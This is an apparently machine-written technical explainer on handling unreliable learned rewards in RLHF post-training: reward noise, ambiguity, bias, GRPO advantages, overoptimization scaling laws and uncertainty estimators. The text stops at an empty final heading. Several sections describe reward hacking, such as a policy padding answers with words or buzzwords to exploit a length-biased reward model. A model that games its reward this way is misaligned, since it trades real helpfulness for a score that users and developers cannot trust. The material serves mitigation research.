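# Learning from unreliable rewards in post-training: reliability weights and confidence-based reward transformation

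## How a learned reward steers post-training

Pretraining fits a large generative model to text, images or video, and post-training then shifts the model toward outputs that people want. For most tasks nobody can write down a formula for what people want, so developers learn one from judgments made by people or another AI system. They train a separate network to predict those judgments, then adjust the generative model until its outputs score well on that network. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

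Some of the reward model's scores are wrong and others are based on very little data, but ordinary training gives them all the same influence. Reliability weights and confidence-based reward transformations are two ways to address this. A reliability weight scales the influence of a judgment, score or training step by how much it can be trusted. A confidence-based reward transformation replaces the raw score, before optimization, with a function of the score and the confidence in it. Both modify the standard pipeline, in which preference labels are used to train the reward model and its scores are used to update the generative model.

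### From labels to scores

Researchers call the generative model the policy. Given a prompt x, it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y. A human or AI annotator creates a preference label by comparing two outputs for the same prompt and picking the better one. The label records which output the annotator preferred, but not how strongly.

To turn many such verdicts into numbers, most pipelines use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that the first output wins:

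P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. The reward model is the network that produces these scores, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimizes, over all labeled pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Each pair pulls on the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gives to the recorded winner. That strength is 0.12 for a pair ranked correctly by two points and 0.88 for a pair ranked the wrong way by two points. A pair that an annotator mislabeled by mistake therefore pulls hard on a reward model that has otherwise learned the right answer.

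The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model of this kind gives no measure of its own uncertainty, and that the usual loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same hard label.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximize

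average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference policy, normally the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π₀) over the policy's own outputs. The KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The optimal policy has a closed form. Let q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where π₀ is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). Only the KL term depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π = q, so q is the optimal policy.

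The exponential amplifies reward errors when β is small. If two outputs are equally likely under π₀ and score one point apart, the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates an output by half a point, then at β = 0.1 that output's odds relative to the other outputs are about 148 times too high.

The closed form can also be solved for the reward, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows. The reward equals β log(π / π₀) plus β log Z(x), and the second term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train a policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The policy still contains an implicit reward, and errors in the labels still affect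 it.

### The advantage, GRPO and Dr.GRPO

Nobody can compute q for a real language model because there are too many possible outputs. Training instead samples outputs and updates the policy in small steps. The update for each output is its advantage times the direction that raises its log-probability. The advantage is the output's reward minus the average reward for that prompt under the current policy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, emphasize the sign of the advantage because, on its own, a positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If an error in the reward model turns a negative advantage positive, training reinforces an output it should have made less likely.

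Someone has to estimate that average reward. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped this network. Their Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt (64 in their runs), scores them all, and standardizes the rewards within the group:

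advantage of output i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

They also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss, so that it does not enter this calculation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the optimization. Their variant, Dr.GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group mean from each reward. It also stops dividing each output's loss by its length, which in GRPO had penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

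*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four responses to a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. One response is concise and useful. Another ignores the request for brevity and is full of bold type and buzzwords, yet the reward model gives it by far the highest score. The four scores have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 6.6.

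| Response | Reward | Dr.GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded with buzzwords | 20 | +11 | +1.67 |
| Concise and useful | 8 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Third response | 5 | −4 | −0.61 |
| Fourth response | 3 | −6 | −0.91 |

The signs agree in both columns, and both methods push the useful response down. Its own score may be fair, but the padded response's inflated score of 20 raises the group mean above it. One bad score therefore changes the update for every other output in its group. If the padded response had scored 4, the mean would have been 5, and the useful response's advantage would have been +3 under Dr.GRPO and +1.60 under GRPO.

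Implementation details also change the GRPO advantages. *OR Else* (2026) mentions the convention for computing the standard deviation and the small constant that prevents division by zero. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four, the padded response gets an advantage of +1.44.

Whether dividing by the standard deviation is a flaw depends on the reward. Liu and colleagues had in mind math problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the policy produces eight answers to a problem. Under GRPO, a right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one, and +1 if four are right. The total size of the eight advantages with one right answer is 66% of the total with four under GRPO, and 44% under Dr.GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general rule that this total grows with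 the group's standard deviation under GRPO and with its square under Dr.GRPO. In the paper's toy simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the hardest quarter to an average solve rate of 0.99, so its extra weight on problems with few right or few wrong answers can be useful when the reward is right.

The case for dividing by the standard deviation looks weaker with a learned reward. If the four scores above shrink to 0.20, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, the GRPO advantages do not change, while Dr.GRPO's largest falls to 0.11. Scores that close together may differ mostly through reward-model error, which standardization would amplify. Dr.GRPO avoids this, but prompts with widely spread scores then dominate the training.

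A language model makes one decision per token and usually gets its reward once, at the end. The same method applies to diffusion models, which generate an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each denoising step can be treated as a decision, because the policy draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a distribution whose probabilities it can compute. The finished picture gets the score, and training makes all the steps that led to it more or less likely, depending on the picture's advantage.

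### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization, often called reward hacking, is training past the point where a rising learned reward still reflects rising true quality. Observing it requires measuring true quality at many stages of training, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense with a synthetic design. Its models, from the GPT-3 family, are now old, but much of the later work still uses its method.

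"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, a stand-in for human preference. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. The paper used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimized a policy against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. During optimization it also tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

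The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the decline that eventually outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Fitted on data up to n = 1,000, it still predicted the gold score well at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

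When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the standard KL penalty limits how much the policy gains from reliable and unreliable scores alike, without distinguishing between them. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model trained on, which is one of several kinds of reward error.

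Because the gold model is itself a model, the plots don't show any flaw it shares with its proxies. The experiment also doesn't measure the difference between what annotators mark and what people intend.

Later work has kept the gold model but changed other parts of the setup. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train on labels without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how much optimization a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once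 K exceeds about log M, more optimization adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons raise the supportable K by only about 2.3.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-log curve fit the results well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit about equally well. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs, and did not train a policy. So the slow growth with data seems solid, but its exact form seems less certain, and its transfer to reinforcement learning is a reasonable guess.

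### Three places to adjust trust

A developer who doubts part of the signal can step in at the label, at the reward or at the update.

A developer can intervene at the label by multiplying a doubtful pair's loss by a small weight or by replacing the hard verdict with a probability, which changes the scores the reward model learns. This happens before policy training starts, so it can do little about outputs the policy later produces that are far from any labeled pair.

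Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its reward before passing it to the optimizer. For an output whose uncertain true reward is treated as normally distributed with estimated mean m and variance v, Hahami and colleagues derive an adjusted reward of m − v/(2β), where β is the same as in the KL penalty. This requires an estimate of v for every output, which an ordinary reward model does not provide.

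During the policy update, the developer can leave the reward score unchanged and scale the advantage instead. Ono and colleagues shrink advantages whose sign would flip under a small change to the reward model, and Pan and colleagues reduce the influence of outputs whose reward has a wide prediction interval.

Lowering a suspect reward and down-weighting its advantage have different effects when each advantage depends on the whole group's rewards. In the earlier example of four responses, suppose the developer distrusts the padded response's reward of 20. Cutting that reward to 4 raises the useful response's advantage from −1 to +3 under Dr.GRPO. Multiplying the padded response's advantage by 0.1 instead reduces it from +11 to +1.1 but leaves the useful response's advantage at −1, so training still pushes the useful response's probability down.

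When all four scores are equally doubtful, however, weighting the advantages works better than changing the rewards. Subtracting the same penalty from each reward leaves the advantages unchanged in either algorithm, because the group mean drops by the same amount. Multiplying each reward by 0.1 also leaves them unchanged under GRPO, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. But multiplying the four advantages by 0.1 cuts that prompt's influence on the policy to a tenth.

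## Random noise, real disagreement and systematic error

A reward score can be wrong for four reasons, and a method that handles one of them can make another worse. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can illustrate all four. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53.

An annotator who prefers the short answer may click on the long one by mistake, which is label noise. Annotators may also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because some want detail and others want a quick answer. This kind of disagreement is called ambiguity. The reward model may have been trained on too few pairs like this one, so that its scores depend partly on chance in training, which is ignorance. Finally, it may have learned to add points for length on every prompt, which is systematic error.

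A common division separates only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from unfamiliar inputs, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among models and aleatoric uncertainty from variability among annotators. But variability among annotators includes both accidental mistakes and differences in taste, and neither measure detects a bias that all the models and annotators share.

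The usual remedies work on some of the four conditions and not on others:

| Condition | More comparisons | More annotators per pair | Averaging several reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Reveal the right order, but the score gap stays too small | Same effect, pair by pair | Little help if all learned from the same labels |
| Ambiguity | Measure the split but don't remove it | Same | No help |
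| Ignorance | Remove it if they cover the outputs in question | Little help | Removes the part due to chance in training |
| Systematic error | Help only if the new labels lack the bias | No help if annotators share the bias | No help if the models share the bias |

### Swapped labels

Suppose annotators record the opposite of their verdict with probability ε, whichever output they prefer. If the first output truly wins with probability p, it wins in the records with probability

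q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.20, q is 0.74. The Bradley–Terry gap between two scores is log(q / (1 − q)), so a reward model that fits these labels learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. It still ranks the two outputs correctly, because q stays on the same side of 0.5 as p whenever ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5, q is 0.5 for every pair, so the labels contain no information about which output is better.

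Strong preferences shrink the most:

| True preference | True gap | Recorded at 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

Random noise mainly makes the policy shift too little toward the better output. With β = 1 and two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy favors the better one by 9 to 1 under the true reward gap and by 2.8 to 1 under the fitted one. A developer who knows ε can correct the training loss for it.

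Flips also make small samples less reliable. If five annotators vote on the 0.90 pair, their majority picks the wrong output about 1% of the time without flips and 11% of the time with them. Adding annotators fixes this but costs more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that audio ratings need three or four raters per item for moderate reliability, and about nine times the usual annotation cost for good reliability.

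*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. One way to check this is to ask the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response both times in 68% of them. Where they had first called a response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. If each participant had a fixed preference and each answer had an independent 20% chance of being flipped, the two answers would also match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). But the sample is small, and someone who is nearly indifferent can change their answer without making a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a larger change, in which an annotator rated the same neutral answer about Kanye West 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

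A constant flip rate is also a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the same annotator can be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. If the flip rate is higher on hard prompts, their score gaps shrink more than those on easy prompts. If most annotators miss a subtle factual error, the flip rate for that pair exceeds one half. At ε = 0.6, a true preference of 0.90 is recorded as 0.42, which reverses the order. More annotators would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order, so this mistake behaves as systematic error.

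### A bias toward length

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. Suppose the short necklace answer is truly better by 2.20 points, but the reward model adds one point for every 100 words. The long answer's 303 extra words add 3.03 points, so it leads by 0.83. The reward model gives it a 70% chance of winning when its true chance is 10%.

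The policy can exploit this by adding 300 words to earn another three points, whether or not they help anyone. It can't exploit random swaps this way when labels are plentiful, because the swaps are unrelated to any feature it could reproduce. In a small dataset, however, swaps can correlate with some feature by chance, and the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

A synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) separates random error from systematic error. Each output has 20 random features, and a fixed set of weights turns them into its true reward. Simulated humans compare outputs by their true rewards plus random noise. A simulated biased teacher makes no random errors, but its weights point in a slightly different direction from the true ones.

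The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage labels will do. In this design, a teacher whose weights are at 45 degrees to the true weights mislabels a quarter of all pairs, the same share as a human who swaps a quarter of the labels at random. A reward model fitted to enough of the human's labels still recovers the direction of the true weights, but one fitted to the teacher's labels recovers the direction of the teacher's weights, however many labels it gets.

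### Ten reward models, one output

When a reward model hasn't learned how to judge an output, the score it gives depends on chance. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on the same data and compared their scores for the same outputs.

They started with Gemma-2B-it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained it with a single scoring layer on about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They stopped early, when the loss reached 0.3. Then they attached nine more scoring layers, froze the rest of the network and trained the ten layers, which have 20,480 weights in total.

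The researchers used four parts of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. They took the preferred response in each pair and computed the variance of its ten scores. The variances ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 and a median above 3 in every part. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, and a two-point lead raises a response's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%.

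Raw scores can exaggerate how much the models disagree, because only differences between scores matter. Banerjee and Gopalan also measured the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. This gap varied substantially across the ten models, so a constant offset doesn't explain the spread.

The cause of the spread is less clear. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, attribute it to limited data and the randomness of training. But the ten models are linear layers on the same frozen network, all trained on the same pairs. The loss for such a layer is convex, so longer training should bring all ten close to the same solution. They got only half a pass through the data, which suggests that much of the spread comes from different starting weights and short training. Ten networks trained separately on fresh labels could differ by more or by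 less.

Averaging the ten scores cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. The average score was higher for the preferred response in 95.6% of the chat pairs but in only 44.5% of the hard chat pairs, which is worse than chance.

### What a split vote can mean

Suppose many annotators compare two outputs and 74% choose the first. With 20% flips, this is what a true preference of 0.90 looks like. With no flips at all, it is a real division of opinion in which 26% of people want the second output. Solving the flip equation for p gives a whole range of answers that fit equally well:

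| Assumed flip rate | True preference that gives a 74/26 vote |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.90 |
| 26% | 1.00 |

More votes make the 74% more precise but can't show which row is right. The reward model learns the same gap of 1.05 in every case.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotators per pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures don't count pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted their causes into ten categories. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth in both. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

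That conclusion seems plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote. The frequency of split votes doesn't settle it either, because four annotators who agreed on the better response but slipped independently about 12% of the time would still split on 39% of pairs. The pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, are better evidence because slips seem less likely to explain them.

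Asking the same annotators again would distinguish random noise from real disagreement. If everyone prefers the first output but picks the other by mistake 26% of the time, each annotator repeats their earlier choice in only 62% of cases (0.74² + 0.26²). If 74% of people firmly prefer one output and 26% the other, everyone repeats their earlier choice. Most preference datasets record each annotator's verdict on a pair only once, so they can't be used for this test.

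Labels on individual responses can also expose some slips. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards a comparison if its quality labels contradict the verdict, for example if the chosen response is labeled "normal" and the rejected one "good". This filter misses any slip that leaves the labels consistent with the verdict.

### Anchoring the variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use labels on individual responses to measure how far opinions of a response spread. In their model the value of an output is not a single number but a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The first output beats the second with probability

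Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying every r and every s by ten changes nothing. A gap of 0.64 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 74% preference, and so does a gap of 6.4 with a standard deviation of 10. Votes alone therefore can't determine the size of s.

To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, which they call anchors. One records whether an output's value reaches a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂. If the probabilities of a yes are q₁ and q₂, and zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), then

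s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of judgments place an output above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. If the first figure is 98% instead, z₁ = 2, so r is still 1 but s falls to 1. A single threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns, r and s.

They train a reward model with two output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance, on votes and anchors together. In simulations, where they knew the true values, this model recovered both r and s, but a version trained on votes alone did not. The anchored model still outperformed the votes-only model when they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

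Public preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so for the real data they generated them with AI, scoring every response with an existing reward model or a DeepSeek model as judge and setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the anchored versions picked the preferred response on RewardBench 78% to 82% of the time, against 72% to 76% for models without anchors. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model got 59.3% and the version anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 58.2%. The RewardBench gain may come partly from the information in the AI scores, which the models without anchors never received.

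Careless judgments and differences of taste both widen the distribution of opinions, so even a perfect estimate of s would not be enough to tell which caused the spread. The proof also assumes that anchors and votes come from the same distribution of values. This may not hold for AI-generated anchors, because a DeepSeek model's scores need not vary the way people's opinions do.

### A minority preference

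In the earlier 74/26 vote, the 26% might be people who use screen readers and want plain text, while everyone else likes headings and bullet points. A developer who assumes 20% label noise will estimate the true preference for formatting at 0.90. This attributes 18 of the 26 percentage points to slips and so discards most of a real preference. Replacing the votes with a single majority label discards all of it.

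Using the uncorrected votes doesn't protect the minority either. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy reproduces the vote shares, so it produces plain text 26% of the time (10% after the mistaken correction). With β = 0.1, the odds against plain text are about 35,000 to 1, even if every label is correct. The policy can serve both groups only if its input includes information about the user.

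Zhang and colleagues found that the scores from standard reward models tend not to reflect disagreement among annotators. Even after training on every individual label, the models favored one response about as strongly on pairs that split the annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards distinguished the two kinds of pairs better.

Estimating each annotator's reliability can also hurt the minority. The statistical review describes models that give each annotator a single "rationality" parameter. If such a model also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, it will tend to rate a person who consistently wants plain text as less rational than the rest.

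Penalizing spread carries a similar risk. Fang and colleagues scored several responses by a low quantile of the estimated reward distribution, r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s with a small q, and selected the one with the highest score. This lowers the reward of responses that divide opinion. Lower quantiles led to higher scores from a gold reward model, but that model gives each response one score for everyone, so the test can't detect a loss to people who prefer the divisive responses.

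If the screen-reader users choose plain text again a week later, their choices probably weren't random slips. But consistency doesn't prove that a choice is a legitimate preference, because an annotator who never checks facts will also choose the same confident, false answer twice. Telling a preference from a bias takes information that the votes don't contain, such as a fact check or the annotator's reasons, and sometimes a decision about whose preferences the policy should serve.

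## Estimating how far a reward can be trusted

Before weighting or adjusting a reward, a developer needs to estimate how inaccurate it may be. Some estimators measure how much the score would change if training had gone differently, which detects gaps in what the reward model has learned. Others measure how much the judgments behind the score vary, which detects label noise and ambiguity. None of them detects a bias shared by all the labels, because they all learn from those labels.

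### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights, like the ten compared earlier. The mean of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation u is its uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of several estimators, turns each score r into an interval from r − c·u to r + c·u, where c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and two outputs score 2 and 1, each with u = 0.5. The gap between their scores could be anything from 0 to 2, so the first output's chance of being preferred is between 50% and 88%.

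The models' scores need centering before their standard deviation can measure disagreement. If one model scores two outputs 5 and 3 and another scores them 15 and 13, the models agree completely about the comparison, yet the standard deviation of each output's score is 7.1. *RewardUQ* penalizes the square of r(winner) + r(loser) during training, which pulls every model's scores toward zero. Another penalty keeps each model's weights near their random starting values so that the models stay different. The developer chooses the strength of this second penalty, which affects how much the models disagree. The raw standard deviation therefore can't be interpreted until it is compared with actual errors.

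Training several full-size reward models takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the amount needed. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed, adds the product BA of two much thinner matrices, and trains only B and A. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained five such adapters on one language model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this meant training 1.25% of the parameters.

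Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA adapters gave poor uncertainty estimates, probably because the adapters were too similar. To make them differ more, they stack the adapters' A matrices and encourage a large nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so that enlarging the weights alone doesn't increase the result. If two adapters' A matrices each have a single row of length one, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

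On Anthropic's Helpful dataset, a single fully fine-tuned Llama 2 reward model picked the preferred response 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diversified one. On a summarization dataset with a much smaller model, all three were within 0.3 points of each other. These accuracies and the calibration error that Zhai and colleagues also report describe the averaged score, so they don't show whether outputs with a larger spread in scores have larger errors.

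Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single model. It switches off a random part of the network on each of several passes and measures how much the score varies.

### A Bayesian last layer

An ensemble samples a handful of plausible reward models. A Bayesian last layer describes a whole distribution of them, but only lets the final layer vary. A frozen language model turns an output into a list of numbers z, called its embedding, and the reward is the weighted sum θᵀz. Before training, the weights θ have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. After training, the Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of weights that still fit the data with a normal one, centered on the best fit and with covariance H⁻¹, where

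H = λI + Σ w · (z_winner − z_loser)(z_winner − z_loser)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability for the recorded winner. The uncertainty of an output's reward is u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose the embedding has two numbers, λ = 1, and there are 100 training pairs. In every pair, the outputs differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second, and p is 0.5, so w is 0.25. The diagonal entries of H are therefore 26 and 1. An output with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√26, or 0.20. An output with embedding (0, 1) still has an uncertainty of 1, as it did before training, because the pairs contained no information about the second number.

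This estimator detects uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, but only when the embedding captures the relevant differences between outputs. Two outputs with the same embedding get the same reward and the same uncertainty, even if one contains an error that the embedding omits.

The uncertainty also barely responds to label noise. Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of the difference between their embeddings but leaves the product in H unchanged, so the labels affect H only through w. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out w to save computation, which makes the uncertainty independent of the labels. Since w never exceeds 0.25, leaving it out also makes the uncertainty too small wherever data are plentiful. In the example, the uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A larger c can correct this on average, but it can't account for differences in w from pair to pair.

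The ETH researchers tested four estimators: an ensemble of small reward heads on a frozen network, a LoRA ensemble, dropout, and the Bayesian last layer. They trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. They called a verdict confident if the two outputs' intervals didn't overlap. Their ranking score rises with confident correct verdicts and falls with confident wrong ones.

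The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Both estimators that keep the network frozen did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. When they started from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the network itself during training. This fits the limitation above, because a frozen network can't add missing information to its embeddings.

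The intervals were well calibrated by the paper's own measure, with errors below 0.01, but this measure only penalizes intervals that are too narrow. An estimator that gave every preference an interval of 0% to 100% would get a perfect score, so a low error is weak evidence of a good estimator unless it also gives many confident, correct verdicts.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

Developers can also train the mean-and-variance model described earlier on preference labels alone. Its formula for the chance of winning comes from the difference between two rewards. Suppose the rewards of two outputs are independent and normally distributed, with means r₁ and r₂ and variances s₁² and s₂². Their difference is then also normal, with mean m = r₁ − r₂ and variance S = s₁² + s₂². The first output wins when the difference is positive. If Z is a standard normal variable,

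P(first wins) = P(m + √S · Z > 0) = P(Z > −m/√S) = Φ(m/√S)

The last step holds because the normal distribution is symmetric. Louis Thurstone proposed this model in 1927. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes logistic noise of a fixed size and so has no variance to learn.

Training minimizes −log Φ(m/√S), where m is now the recorded winner's mean minus the loser's. The effect of S depends on whether the means already have the right order:

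| Variance S | Loss, right order (m = 1) | Loss, wrong order (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.18 |

The derivative shows the same pattern for any values. With t = m/√S and φ the standard normal density, the derivative of the loss with respect to S is

φ(t)/Φ(t) · t/(2S)

Everything here is positive except t, which has the same sign as m. Training therefore lowers S when the order is right and raises it when the order is wrong. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes the same behavior in a related model.

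With many labels for the same comparison, these pushes balance when Φ(m/√S) equals the share of votes for the first output. If m is fixed at 1, a 90% share gives S = 0.61 and a 74% share gives S = 2.42. The variance S, like the votes, doesn't distinguish label noise from ambiguity.

A larger S also weakens a pair's pull on the means. For a pair ordered the wrong way by one point, that pull is 1.53 at S = 1 and 0.57 at S = 4. The model thus learns something like a reliability weight during training. This helps when the label is wrong, but when the label is right and the reward model is wrong, a larger S reduces the pressure to correct the means, so the model can treat a fixable mistake as noise.

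A single pair also can't show which output's score is uncertain. The loss depends on the variances s₁² and s₂² only through their sum, so variances of 1 and 3 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2. After a wrong ordering, the gradient pushes both variances up equally, even if only one of the scores caused the error.

Comparing each output with several others helps, but only when there are enough outputs. For n outputs, there are 2n − 2 unknowns: n − 1 gaps between means plus n variances, minus one for the overall scale, which can't be determined from votes. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one win rate. Three outputs therefore give only three win rates for four unknowns. The counts first match at four outputs, where there are six unknowns and six pairs, and every pair needs a reliable win rate. Few preference datasets come close to this. In practice, the network compensates for the missing comparisons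 by predicting similar variances for outputs with similar embeddings.

Fang and colleagues found that, without their anchor labels, such a model trained on the HelpSteer2 votes predicted means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation added little information beyond the mean. Adding the anchor labels weakened this correlation.

A variance head doesn't reliably detect when a model lacks relevant training data either. The variance is a learned prediction, like the mean, and both are unreliable on an output unlike anything in the training data. An ensemble of models that each predict a mean and a variance could separate scatter in the labels from a lack of relevant data. The average predicted variance would reflect the scatter, while differences among the predicted means would reflect the lack of data.

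### UARM's intervals

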